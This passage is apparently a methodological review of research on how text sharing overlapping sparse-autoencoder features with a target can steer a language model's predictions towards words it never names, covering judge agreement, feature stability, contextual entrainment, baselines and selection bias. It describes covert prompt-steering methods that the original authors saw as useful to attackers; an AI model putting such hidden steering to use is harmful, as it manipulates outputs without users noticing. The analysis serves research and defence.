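At least one judge found a relation in 27.7% of all pairs. The agreement of about 80% looks high, but two judges who answer "unrelated" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

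$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For Pythia-70M, $p_e$ is 0.108 × 0.287 + 0.892 × 0.713 = 0.667, so kappa is (0.803 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667), or 0.408. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is no higher than chance.

Across both models, DeepSeek-V3 labeled 9.5% of pairs as related and GPT-5-mini labeled 26.8%. Since 27.7% of pairs were labeled related by at least one judge, 8.6% must have been labeled related by both. GPT-5-mini therefore labeled as related about nine in ten of the pairs that DeepSeek-V3 did, plus many more. The judges seem to differ mainly in how weak a connection they count, so a reasonable estimate of the share of related pairs could be anywhere from 9% to 28%.

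A lenient judge will find connections between almost any two topics, so neither figure shows whether overlapping features are more related than others. The researchers ran a second test with 3,800 pairs. They matched each high-interference pair with a pair from the same layer that had almost the same description similarity but interference below 0.1. They then asked GPT-5-mini which of the two pairs was more related, without indicating which had high interference. It chose the high-interference pair 64.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.8% to 65.8%).

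If overlap had nothing to do with meaning, the result should have been close to 50%. Suppose that GPT-5-mini always recognises a real relation, that only high-interference pairs have one, and that it guesses otherwise. If a share $q$ of the high-interference pairs is related, it will choose high-interference pairs at a rate of $q + (1-q)/2$. Setting this equal to the observed 0.643 gives $q = 0.286$, close to the 27.7% from the first test. The assumptions are crude and the match may be a coincidence, but both tests are consistent with a minority of high-interference pairs being related and the rest having no link that the judges could detect.

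Gong and colleagues take the results as support for their selection method, which is fair in most cases. But the comparison pairs had equally dissimilar descriptions, so GPT-5-mini must have detected connections that the description similarity missed. The procedure therefore lets some related features through. Language models are also an imperfect test of relatedness because they may have learned the same faint associations as the models under study. The researchers suggest testing people, who might recognise such links without being able to explain them.

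### Cards, Beethoven and shared word forms

One pair that GPT-5-mini classified as related joined playing cards with economics researchers. They are connected by spelling, because "Card" is also an economist's surname. In another pair, one feature responded to the letters "acher" and the other to researchers on the minimum wage, including one named Wascher. A prefix built from the playing-card feature could make "Card" more likely simply because it contains almost the same token, without any overlap between unrelated meanings. Step 8 rejects tokens related to the target in *meaning*, so such a prefix could pass.

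Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap inside models comes from shared spelling. They took 407 words with at least two distinct senses, such as "bank", and compared the neuron activations $O$ for four kinds of sentence pairs. Their ratio is

$$R = \frac{O_{\text{same word, other meaning}} - O_{\text{other word, same meaning}}}{O_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - O_{\text{other word, other meaning}}}$$

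A positive $R$ means that sharing a word form produces more overlap than sharing a meaning. $R$ was positive in all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2, $R$ fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the later layers separate the senses better, but never completely.

SAEs don't remove the problem. Between 18% and 36% of the SAE features active for these words responded about equally to both senses, and an SAE with four times as many features did no better. One GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia has a label about intensifying adjectives and adverbs, but it is active on 47.5% of the inputs and didn't separate the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". Comparing descriptions can easily go wrong if it relies on labels like this one.

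Ait Hou and Hwa measured overlap between neurons, not angles between decoder directions, so we can't tell from their results how many of the 459,229 pairs overlap because of spelling. They recommend checking whether the texts that most activate a feature share a word form. Applying the same check across both features of a pair would take little effort and would have flagged the economist example.

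The Beethoven pair is a harder case. One feature responds to the composer's name and the other to expressions of frustration or annoyance, and both judges found no relation. Gong and colleagues suggest that the two may be related because texts about Beethoven often mention his deafness and suffering. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the overlap, and a similar explanation could be invented for many pairs. Their explanation would be more convincing if words of frustration were more common near Beethoven's name than near other composers' names.

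### Accident or weak association?

The overlap in pairs that appear unrelated may be an accident of superposition, or it may reflect a weak association in the training text that the model has learned but readers don't notice.

Small networks can learn to place associated features close together. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles if there was room and close together if there was not. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues tested this with real word statistics in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). They recorded which of 10,000 common words occur in each stretch of a text collection and trained a network to compress and reconstruct these records. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, which helped the reconstruction because a text that contains one of the words often contains the other. This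 kind of overlap was strongest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, as language model training often does.

December and Christmas are an obvious pair, so the experiment doesn't establish that models also store associations too weak for people to notice. Many overlaps occur in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, which is better evidence of such associations. Accidental overlaps should differ between separately trained models, just as interference weights differed between the two copies of Olah and colleagues' toy network. But some matches will arise by chance, because a single SAE with 32,768 features has about 537 million possible pairs, and two pairs count as a match if their descriptions have a similarity above 0.5. Repeating the search after randomly reassigning the descriptions would show how many chance matches to expect.

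Interference values alone can't show whether two features are related. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high cosine similarity between two decoder directions shows only that the features write in similar directions. The features may never be active on the same tokens, and one may have no effect on the other.

A more direct test would use the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. If overlaps reflect associations, the tokens that activate two overlapping features should appear near each other more often than the tokens that activate two equally dissimilar features with low interference. Another test would be to train the same model several times from different random starting points and check which overlaps return, as learned ones should and most accidental ones should not. Gong and colleagues published their code but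 withheld the list of shared overlaps because it could help attackers, so anyone running these tests would first have to reconstruct it.

If a prefix works because the model has learned an association, the prefix is related to its target after all, and a count of word co-occurrences could reveal the relation. Both kinds of overlap probably exist, and the forced choice suggests that at least some overlaps are meaningful.

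### How reliable are SAE features?

This assumes that the SAE has found features that belong to the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical activations, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two SAEs with 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. A convincing description doesn't guarantee that a feature belongs to the model either. One feature that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had an accurate description but no counterpart in the other run.

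Features recur more often in some other settings. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) ran three SAEs on Pythia-70M. About 64% of the features recurred in all three when each SAE could use 64 features at a time, but only 3% did when it could use 256.

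The SAEs from Neuronpedia are hard to place in this range. The one for Pythia-70M has four times as many features as those of Lim and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share fewer features between runs. But the Pythia-70M SAE uses an older design that they found more stable.

Instability affects the interference values too. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the unstable features of different runs lie in roughly the same region of the activation space, but each run divides that region into different features. Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.5 in one run may therefore have no equivalent pair in another. Unstable features also had little influence on the model's predictions and tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. The "acher" feature looks like one of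 these unstable features, and a prefix based on such a feature would probably be weak.

However, Lim and colleagues found that features that overlap strongly with others were more stable, recurring across runs more often than isolated features, contrary to their expectation. They measured overlap as a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one had the greater overlap about 82% of the time. Close neighbours therefore seem to reflect something lasting in the model's activations, though they may simply have related meanings. All the runs used the same model, so the result can't show whether the model would arrange its features the same way if it were trained again.

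These problems affect the explanation of a prefix more than its measured effect. The change in probability comes from running the model itself on ordinary text, so a poor SAE can't make a prefix look more effective than it is. But a poor SAE can lead to weak prefixes or to a wrong explanation of why a prefix works.

Which features the SAE shows as active also depends heavily on the exact input. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for single-token changes that altered which features were active in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. Changing one token could nearly double the overlap between a text's active features and those of an unrelated text. Even replacing a word with a synonym changed about 30% of the active features, although it never switched on or off the features the researchers were tracking.

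The models' own activations seemed to change much less. A simple classifier trained on them could still detect harmful requests, for instance, and missed at most 4.5 percentage points more cases than before. However, each classifier was trained to detect only one broad property, so it could have missed finer changes of the kind a prefix relies on.

For prefixes, the risk arises in steps 8 and 9, when the researchers cut a snippet out of the text where it activated the chosen feature, trim or pad it, and place it in front of a different sentence. There it may activate other features, with other overlaps. Measuring the features again on the finished prefix would show whether the intended one is still active, and how strongly.

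## What the steering is compared with: direct insertion and random text

Comparing a high-interference prefix with random text or direct insertion requires knowing what inserted text does to a prediction in general.

### Why naming a word makes it more likely

An article that has mentioned Paris once will probably mention it again, so a model can predict text better if it gives extra probability to words that have already appeared. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, measured this tendency and named it contextual entrainment. They put four kinds of context before simple factual questions, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and tracked one word from each context.

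| Kind of context | Example | Tracked word |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The five models were GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The tracked word became more likely in all of them, even when the context was a single random token. In Llama-3.1-8B, putting a random token in the context raised that token's logit from 3.19 to 7.19 on average. Niu and colleagues report that the probability typically increased by a factor of 10 to 100. For random tokens, the average probability rose about tenfold in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.00034 to 0.0035, and a hundredfold in the instruction-tuned version.

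These are large factors, but the starting probabilities were tiny, so a random token still ended up well below 1%. The correct answer's average probability in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 38% to 34%. In a test with capital cities, mentioning the wrong capital raised its average rank among the model's predictions from 1,757 to 37.5, and the right capital stayed in first place.

False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Before a question about where Greece is located, "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia". Neither statement is about Greece, so the false one doesn't contradict the correct answer. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment happens regardless of the text's meaning, but that the meaning affects its strength.

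### The attention heads involved

Ignoring what later layers do, one attention head at the last position $i$ changes the logit of a token $w$, whose unembedding column is $u_w$, by

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(x_j W) \cdot u_w$$

A head can promote a token it attends to if its matrix $W$ turns that token's state into a vector close to the token's own column. For example, if a head puts a tenth of its weight on "Promotion" and the product $(x_j W) \cdot u_w$ is 20 (both numbers are invented), it adds 2 to the logit of "Promotion". Two such heads would produce about the rise that Niu and colleagues measured. A high-interference prefix has to use the same route to promote a word that isn't in the text, so the heads can't simply copy that word from one of the prefix's tokens.

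Niu and colleagues searched the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B for those responsible. For each of 15 kinds of fact, they looked for the small group of heads that had to be switched off for the model to most clearly favour the correct answer over the distracting word. Each group contained 30 to 110 heads, about 3–10% of the total. The researchers described the heads as specific to the kind of fact because the groups differed from one kind to another.

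Some of this difference may come from the search itself. Five repeats of the search for capital cities found between 60 and 96 heads each, and any two runs shared 32% to 55% of their combined heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, ran similar searches on the same model for 19 kinds of relation and kept finding many of the same heads. They switched off each group of heads and measured how much of the correct answer's lost lead over the distracting word came back. A score of 1 means all of it did. A group of 80 heads found on a mixture of relations scored 1.46, about the same as groups found on the relation being tested (1.40). Heads that few searches had found scored 0.08. But a group found on one relation worked much better on that relation than on others, so the heads seem to be partly shared and partly specialised.

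### Entrainment of whole sentences

In June 2026, Liu and Chu, in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the idea from single words to sentences. They define entrainment through log-probabilities. If $c$ is the context, $q$ the question and $\pi$ the model's probability, the entrainment of a token $w$ from the context is

$$\Delta \log \pi(w) = \log \pi(w \mid c, q) - \log \pi(w \mid q)$$

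A value of 0.69 means that the context doubled the token's probability. Unlike a change in the token's logit, this measure takes account of competing tokens. For a whole sentence, Liu and Chu average the change over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{i=1}^{|c|} \Big[ \log \pi(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log \pi(c_i \mid q, c_{<i}) \Big]$$

Here $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $c_{<i}$ is the tokens before the $i$-th. The score measures how much more likely the model is to repeat the context as its answer.

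The tests covered 26 models from seven families, using facts and opinions from the World Values Survey. Sentences, including false ones, became more likely after appearing in the context. On 16 kinds of fact, the average score for six models was 2.02, which means a typical token in the sentence became about 7.5 times as probable. About 2–4% of the attention heads turned up in at least half of the searches for individual kinds of fact. Switching these heads off lowered the score to 1.11, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 2.01.

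Entrainment weakened somewhat in larger models. For opinion statements, it fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter one. However, sentences that were neither in the context nor an answer to the question also gained, by roughly 0.4–0.6 in the smallest models and 0.8–1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models pick up more of the context's topic and style. As with priming, inserted text can therefore promote words it doesn't contain.

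### Entrainment is different from induction

Researchers already knew of another form of copying, which they attribute to induction heads. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed A the first time and makes the model more likely to predict B. In an example from Niu and colleagues, a text contains the meaningless sequence "Category 40 ids node struction". When "Category 40 ids node" appears again, the model predicts "struction".

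Entrainment occurs without such a cue, since "promotion" becomes more probable even though the question about mangoes doesn't repeat any earlier text. Niu and colleagues also note that induction copying is largely independent of meaning, whereas entrainment is stronger after false statements.

Many experiments mix entrainment with induction. In "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the repeated wording can lead induction heads to promote "Tokyo". The sentence score has the same problem. To score "France" in "Paris is part of France", Liu and Chu give the model the context, the question and then "Paris is part of", which is an ideal cue for an induction head. The single random token is therefore the cleanest evidence for entrainment.

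This can happen in prefix experiments too. If a snippet contains "to Berlin" and the prompt ends with "we will go to", an induction head could promote "Berlin" regardless of which features the snippet activates. Checking whether the prompt's last words also occur in the prefix would catch these cases.

### Direct insertion combines repetition with meaning

If a prefix names London and "London" becomes more likely, entrainment explains at least part of the gain. Repetition can't explain a rise for "Paris", which the prefix doesn't contain, but the shared topic can. Direct insertion usually produces both effects. Gong and colleagues count any token of the wanted type as a success, so a prefix containing a place name can succeed just by making that name more likely.

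Figures from Niu and colleagues suggest that repeating a word with a related meaning raises its logit hardly more than repeating a random one. In Llama-3.1-8B, related contexts raised the tracked word's logit by 4.08, and inserting random tokens raised their logits by 4.01. The related words still ended up with much higher logits because they started higher, at an average of 8.94 compared with 3.19 for the random tokens. After the insertion, the related words had an average probability of 0.03, about nine times that of the random tokens.

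The test sentences of Gong and colleagues suit the target, which helps both direct insertion and high-interference prefixes, but only direct insertion also benefits from repetition. The gap between their results therefore doesn't measure how much weaker an overlapping feature is than the target's own. One could measure this by inserting some place names and counting only *other* places as successes.

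### Random text is never inert

Random text promotes its own tokens, but it also changes the scores of other tokens. In all five models that Niu and colleagues tested, a random token lowered the correct answer's average logit, by 0.37 to 2.18. When the leading answer's logit falls, words unrelated to the inserted text can move up the ranking.

The effect also depends on the size of the model. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested the same four kinds of context on two model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. The table shows how much the context raised the tracked word's logit in the smallest and largest models of each family.

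| Context | Cerebras-GPT, 111 million | Cerebras-GPT, 13 billion | Pythia, 410 million | Pythia, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | 0.82 | 1.97 | 1.68 | 2.78 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 3.02 | 4.61 | 2.09 | 2.72 |
| Related sentence | 7.06 | 3.90 | 4.78 | 3.69 |
| False statement | 9.69 | 2.30 | 4.85 | 2.06 |

Kukreja and colleagues describe each trend with a power law, $E(N) = aN^b$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. In Cerebras-GPT, $b$ is 0.217 for random tokens and −0.330 for false statements. Doubling the model's size increases the effect of a random token by about 16% and reduces the effect of a false statement by about 20%. The researchers suggest that larger models copy more readily but are better at rejecting content that conflicts with what they have learned.

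Their false statements directly contradict the correct answer, as in "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital. Niu and colleagues used statements about another subject, which did not conflict with a model's knowledge of the answer. Liu and Chu also used false statements about the question's subject, but found that the statements' effect grew slightly with model size. The disagreement could be explained by the different models or by the measure, since the sentence score includes words that the correct answer would share, such as "Tokyo is part of".

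Gong and colleagues compare the effect of prefixes on models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Because the effect of random tokens grows with model size, each model needs its own random baseline.

### The two random baselines of Gong and colleagues

*Signal in the Noise* uses "random" for two comparisons. One is the baseline in the experiment that averages over many target features in the two small models. This baseline consists of snippets from features whose interference with the target is between 0.0 and 0.1. Gong and colleagues decided against truly random tokens because a string of them might activate a feature such as "random tokens" or "spelling error", whose interference with the target they wouldn't know.

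This baseline has the advantage that its snippets come from the same kind of text as the high-interference ones and the researchers edit them in the same way, so style and layout should be similar in both arms. But the reason for avoiding random tokens also applies to these snippets. A snippet activates many features besides the one the researchers sampled, and some of those may overlap strongly with the target. Because the researchers selected the baseline for its low interference, it also can't show what arbitrary text would do.

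The other baseline, a random set of tokens, is used in the experiment on types of word, such as places or numbers. To build it for places in Pythia-70M, Gong and colleagues first had a language model sort the vocabulary by type, which gave 1,938 place tokens. They looked for features that respond strongly to these tokens, then for other features that overlap with those features by more than 0.2 and have a description similarity below 0.3. For each overlapping feature, they collected the tokens that activate it to at least 80% of the peak activation in a text. The random set consists of the tokens they did not collect.

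| Set for places in Pythia-70M | Tokens collected | After removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| High interference (0.5 or more) | 10,185 | 650 |
| Lower interference (0.2 to 0.5) | 34,946 | 25,404 |
| Random | 13,323 | 13,323 |

The first two sets shared 9,535 tokens, which the researchers removed from both. (Subtraction gives 25,411 for the lower set, a negligible seven tokens off the reported count.) This eliminated about 94% of the high-interference tokens. The remaining 650 strongly activate a high-interference feature but none of the lower-interference ones, so they may not be typical of high-interference text.

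The random set isn't an ordinary sample of the vocabulary either, because its tokens don't strongly activate any of the overlapping features. They could be rarer than the other tokens, or more often fragments of words. If every uncollected token goes into the random set, it would also include any place names that no overlapping feature had picked up. Inserting one of those would be direct insertion, which would make the baseline look stronger than it should.

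A token can count as random in one small model and as high-interference in the other, so pooling the two models' sets for the larger models could bring back some of the overlap the researchers had removed. For places, numbers and science words, the boundary between high and lower interference was also different, at 0.5 in Pythia-70M and 0.3 in GPT-2-Small.

The averaged experiment therefore tests whether, among snippets of similar text, more interference with the target gives a larger effect, while the token-type experiment tests whether tokens from overlapping features do better than the rest of the vocabulary. Random tokens succeeded in about a third of the place tests with Pythia-70M, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its baseline.

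### The best of sixteen tries

Because Gong and colleagues recorded only the best version of each snippet, their averaged experiment is open to selection bias, which grows with the number of tries. If $F(v)$ is the probability that one try scores at most $v$, the best of $n$ independent tries scores at most $v$ with probability

$$F(v)^n$$

because every single try has to stay at or below $v$. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) uses this formula for the best of several training runs, but it applies equally well to prefixes. Suppose that the prefixes have no real effect, and that their scores are pure noise with a normal distribution around zero. The average score of the best try is then

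$$\int v\; n\, F(v)^{n-1} f(v)\, dv$$

where $f$ is the density of the distribution. The table gives this average in standard deviations, along with the chance that at least one try passes a cutoff that a single try would pass 5% of the time.

| Number of tries | Average of the best | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 19% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 34% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 56% |
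| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |

If the noise in a probability has a standard deviation of 0.004 (an invented value), the best of 16 prefixes that have no effect will appear to raise the target's probability by about 0.007 on average. If random text gets only four tries, its best will average about 0.004, and the selected text will seem almost twice as effective only because it had more tries. Gong and colleagues also tried 16 strengths when they steered with directions calculated from individual tokens. Different strengths of the same direction, or versions of the same snippet, give related results, so the bias would be smaller than with 16 independent tries.

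"Noise" here means chance variation in how a particular prefix interacts with a particular sentence. Running the same prefix with the same prompt again gives the same probabilities, but a prefix might raise the probability of "Paris" after one sentence about travel and lower it after the next. Someone who tested only the first sentence would mistake an accident for a general effect.

Giving every arm the same number of tries removes much of the problem, but not all of it. If high-interference and random prefixes both had an average effect of zero, but with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.004, the best of 16 would average 0.011 for the high-interference prefixes and 0.007 for the random ones. Only testing the chosen prefixes on new sentences would show that neither effect carries over.

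Gong and colleagues don't report how many versions of a snippet they tried in each arm. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) points out that machine learning researchers usually don't report how many models they trained, and that results from different teams then can't be compared directly, because the best result improves with the number trained. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge and colleagues recommend reporting the expected best result for each number of tries.

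Selection also affects the list of feature pairs that recur across models, such as data types and places. Gong and colleagues found these pairs by starting from the test cases where high-interference tokens had the greatest advantage over the other sets. The list is useful for examples and hypotheses, but the advantage in those cases isn't evidence that such pairs work in general.

### Random strings that earn their score

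Selection can also find random text with a real effect. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied the short text between an input and a model's answer, such as "Answer:" after a film review that the model must classify as positive or negative. They generated 160 random strings, chose the one with the highest accuracy on 64 examples, and measured its accuracy on a separate test set. They compared it with OPRO, a method in which a language model writes candidate texts and uses the scores of earlier ones to improve them. OPRO also had 160 candidates.

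| Text before the answer | GPT-2 Large, average accuracy | GPT-2 XL, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One random string, not selected | 46.9% | 45.1% |
| "Answer:" | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| Best of 160 random strings | 62.3% | 61.5% |
| Best of 160 candidates from OPRO | 62.0% | 63.9% |

OPRO seems to add about 15 percentage points in GPT-2 Large when compared with one unselected random string. When compared with random strings selected by the same search, it adds nothing in GPT-2 Large and 2.4 points in GPT-2 XL, so most of the apparent benefit of writing sensible text came from searching.

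The selected strings kept their advantage on new examples, so their effect wasn't just selection bias. These strings come after the input and the task is classification, so the numbers don't apply to prefixes. But a prefix experiment could have the same flaw if it searches among high-interference texts and compares the best one with a random text chosen without a search.

### How to make the comparison fair

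A fair experiment would use the same sentences in every arm and include at least the following:

- no prefix
- the target word itself, to measure repetition and meaning together
- other words of the same type, to measure meaning without repetition
- high-interference text
- low-interference text
- text drawn at random, without looking at features, after removing words of the target's type

The inserted texts should be equally long, because a longer prefix gives the model more positions to attend to. They should also contain words of similar frequency and form. For example, a prefix full of capitalised words might make any name more likely, whether or not the prefix's features overlap with those of places. A good control for "(placement from placement)" would be "(engagement from engagement)", if the model splits both into the same number of tokens. It keeps the brackets, the repetition and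 the word ending, but removes the letters "place".

Each arm then needs the same search. For example, the researchers could take 40 target words, try 16 candidates per target in each arm, choose the best on 50 sentences, and test it on 200 new ones. This gives 8,000 final measurements per arm, but the 200 for each target are not independent because they share one prefix. A safer analysis would average the results for each target and compare the 40 averages between arms.

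Running many statistical tests also makes false positives more likely. Gong and colleagues run 40, comparing high-interference tokens with random ones for eight types of word in five models. If the high-interference tokens had no advantage anywhere, about two tests would still reach the usual 5% significance level by chance, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 87%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result needs a p-value below 0.00125. The comparisons that Gong and colleagues mark as significant at 0.001 would meet this threshold, if their calculation correctly handles repeated uses of the same sentence or token.

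Besides the target's rank, the researchers should record its logit and those of its main competitors. A place name that enters the top ten because its own logit rose is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than one that enters because the prefix lowered the logits of the words ranked above it.

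## What the experiments found, in small models and in larger ones

Gong and colleagues tested overlapping features in two ways. In small models, they averaged the effects of steering and of prefixes over many target features. In five models, they counted how often a prefix moved a word of a given type, such as a place or a colour, into the top predictions. The same shift can look large on one measure and small on another, so the results are hard to interpret without knowing how each measure is defined.

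### Three measures of a shift

Let $O$ be the list of a model's most probable next tokens before an intervention, and $\tilde{O}$ the list afterwards. In the first version of the study, each list holds ten tokens. The target set $T$ contains the tokens whose embeddings lie closest to that of the target feature's strongest token. (An embedding is the vector with which a model first represents a token.) Weighted cosine similarity compares each predicted token with its closest match in the target set, and weights the result by the token's probability $p_t$:

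$$c(O, T) = \sum_{t \in O} p_t \, \max_{u \in T} \cos(e_t, e_u)$$

Weighted overlap adds up the probabilities of those predictions that belong to the target set and ignores all others:

$$w(O, T) = \sum_{t \in O \cap T} p_t$$

The averaged results are mostly relative changes, for example

$$\frac{w(\tilde{O}, T) - w(O, T)}{w(O, T)}$$

The third measure is a success rate, the share of trials in which a token of the wanted type enters the top 30 predictions.

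An example with invented numbers shows how the first two differ. Suppose the target set contains "London" and "Paris".

| Predicted token | Similarity to closest target | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| London | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Paris | 1 | not in the list | 0.02 |

Weighted cosine similarity rises from 0.080 to 0.096 (20%), and weighted overlap from 0.02 to 0.04 (100%). Words like "the" contribute to the cosine measure even when they have little to do with the target, which makes its starting value larger and its relative changes smaller.

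The relative change in weighted overlap can be huge when the starting value is tiny. If a model is almost certain of one word, the tenth token on its list may have a probability of only 0.00002. A prefix that raises this to 0.002 makes the token a hundred times as likely, but the model would still choose it only once in 500 tries. One such case can also distort an average. If one sentence in a hundred shows a hundredfold rise and the other 99 don't change, the average relative change is 0.99, which looks as if the target's probability had typically doubled. If the list contained no target token to begin with, the relative change is undefined.

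Weighted cosine similarity has other weaknesses. It rises by 10% if every probability on the list rises by 10%, even though the words' relative probabilities haven't changed. It may also count opposites as matches, because words for opposite emotions occur in similar sentences and tend to have similar embeddings. One published example targeted the feature "expressions of sadness" in GPT-2-Small, using the sentence "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly". Steering brought "grateful", "blessed" and "excited" into the top ten and pushed out "bad" and "guilty", which few readers would call a shift towards sadness.

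The success rate measures only whether a token enters the top ten, which can happen even as the token becomes less likely. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the sentence "Science proves that most infants naturally", "love" entered the top ten although its probability fell by 0.001. The probabilities of competing tokens fell further, with "develop" losing 0.099 and "prefer" 0.051.

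### Steering along a feature's direction

In the averaged steering experiment, Gong and colleagues steered with features from all five ranges of interference. For comparison, they also steered with random feature directions and with the target's own feature direction.

Features that overlapped strongly with the target (high interference) shifted the predictions towards it more than features with little overlap did. In one example with Pythia-70M, the researchers steered with a feature for particular surnames after the words "In the next week, we will go to". "Berlin" gained 0.025 and "London" 0.012.

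The proposed mechanism predicts this relationship, but the measurement is also biased towards it to some extent. A steered direction overlaps completely with itself, so it often promotes its own words more than the target's. In the first version of the study, the researchers excluded results in which the predictions had moved closer to the steering feature than to the target. The averages therefore show how strong the effect was when steering went roughly the intended way, not how often it did. Weakly overlapping features probably failed this test more often, so the exclusion may have raised their averages and made the trend look flatter than it was. It also makes the size of the effect hard to interpret.

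The effect was about a hundred times weaker in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M. The researchers first suggested that GPT-2-Small's greater depth dilutes a change to one layer. They later suspected that many of the sampled targets had no influence on the output. To test this, they steered with each target's own direction and dropped the targets for which even this had little effect. The average effect of the interfering features then rose fivefold in Pythia-70M and a hundredfold in GPT-2-Small, which narrowed the gap between the models to roughly tenfold.

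This explanation fits what Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2, where unstable SAE features have little influence on the model's predictions. Removing stable features did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. A random sample of SAE features will contain many that hardly affect predictions, and steering towards one of those can't achieve much.

After the filtering, Gong and colleagues ran a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B. The three models still differed considerably in weighted cosine similarity. Strongly interfering features raised weighted overlap about a hundredfold in all three. As the invented example shows, the target can remain very unlikely even after an increase this large.

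### Steering along a token's gradient

An SAE direction is only available where someone has trained an SAE. The researchers therefore tried a second way of obtaining a steering vector, which needs only the model and a text that activates the chosen feature. They ran the text through the model and took the token that activated the feature most. If $e_i$ is that token's embedding, $a_i$ the activation at its position in the chosen layer and $v$ a direction in that layer, the token gradient is

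$$g = \frac{\partial\, (a_i \cdot v)}{\partial e_i}$$

The gradient points in the direction where a small change to the embedding would raise the activation along $v$ fastest. The researchers combined such gradients for the layer's neurons into one vector and steered with it.

Token gradients were about ten times as effective as SAE directions, but the effect barely depended on interference. A token from a feature with almost no overlap steered the model towards the target nearly as well as one from a strongly overlapping feature.

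This is a problem for the proposed mechanism. Prefixes are made of tokens, and a token's gradient reflects what the token does inside the model more closely than an SAE direction does. If overlap between features were the main reason why unrelated tokens promote a target, tokens from strongly overlapping features should have had the larger effect here as well. Gong and colleagues point out that the gradients don't depend on the interference levels, which come from the SAE, and that SAE features are partly arbitrary. That is a reasonable defence of the mechanism, since the model's true features might overlap in ways the SAE misses. It is less helpful to someone searching for prefixes, who has to select tokens using the SAE's interference values. If those values don't predict the effect of a token's gradient, they may not predict the token's effect in a prefix either.

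The selected gradients beat random ones. In a check on one layer of Pythia-70M, high-interference features did far better than the random baseline with both kinds of steering vector, whether GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3 had written the feature descriptions. This advantage may arise because the selected tokens strongly activate some feature, which random tokens often don't. A control group of tokens that strongly activate randomly chosen features would distinguish this from an effect of overlap.

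### Prefixes on average

The third averaged experiment used prefixes, which shifted weighted cosine similarity by roughly 10%, far less than steering did. Weighted overlap changed much more in relative terms, as one would expect given its small starting values.

A 10% shift can be small in absolute terms. If weighted cosine similarity starts at 0.080, a 10% shift raises it to 0.088, and a gain of 0.008 in the probability of a single target token would be enough to produce that. The gain in the Paris example, 0.011, is about that size. The 10% figure also describes the best version of each snippet, so part of it comes from selection.

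### Eight types of word in five models

The experiment on word types is easier to interpret because it has a simple outcome and a random comparison in every model. Gong and colleagues compared direct insertion with tokens from the high-interference, low-interference and random sets. The table below gives the success rates, in percent, for six of the eight word types in the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

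| Type of word | Direct insertion | High interference | Low interference | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 37.23 | 28.21 | 23.09 | 24.48 |
| People | 46.27 | 21.90 | 21.13 | 19.61 |
| Animals | 49.32 | 32.80 | 30.79 | 31.43 |
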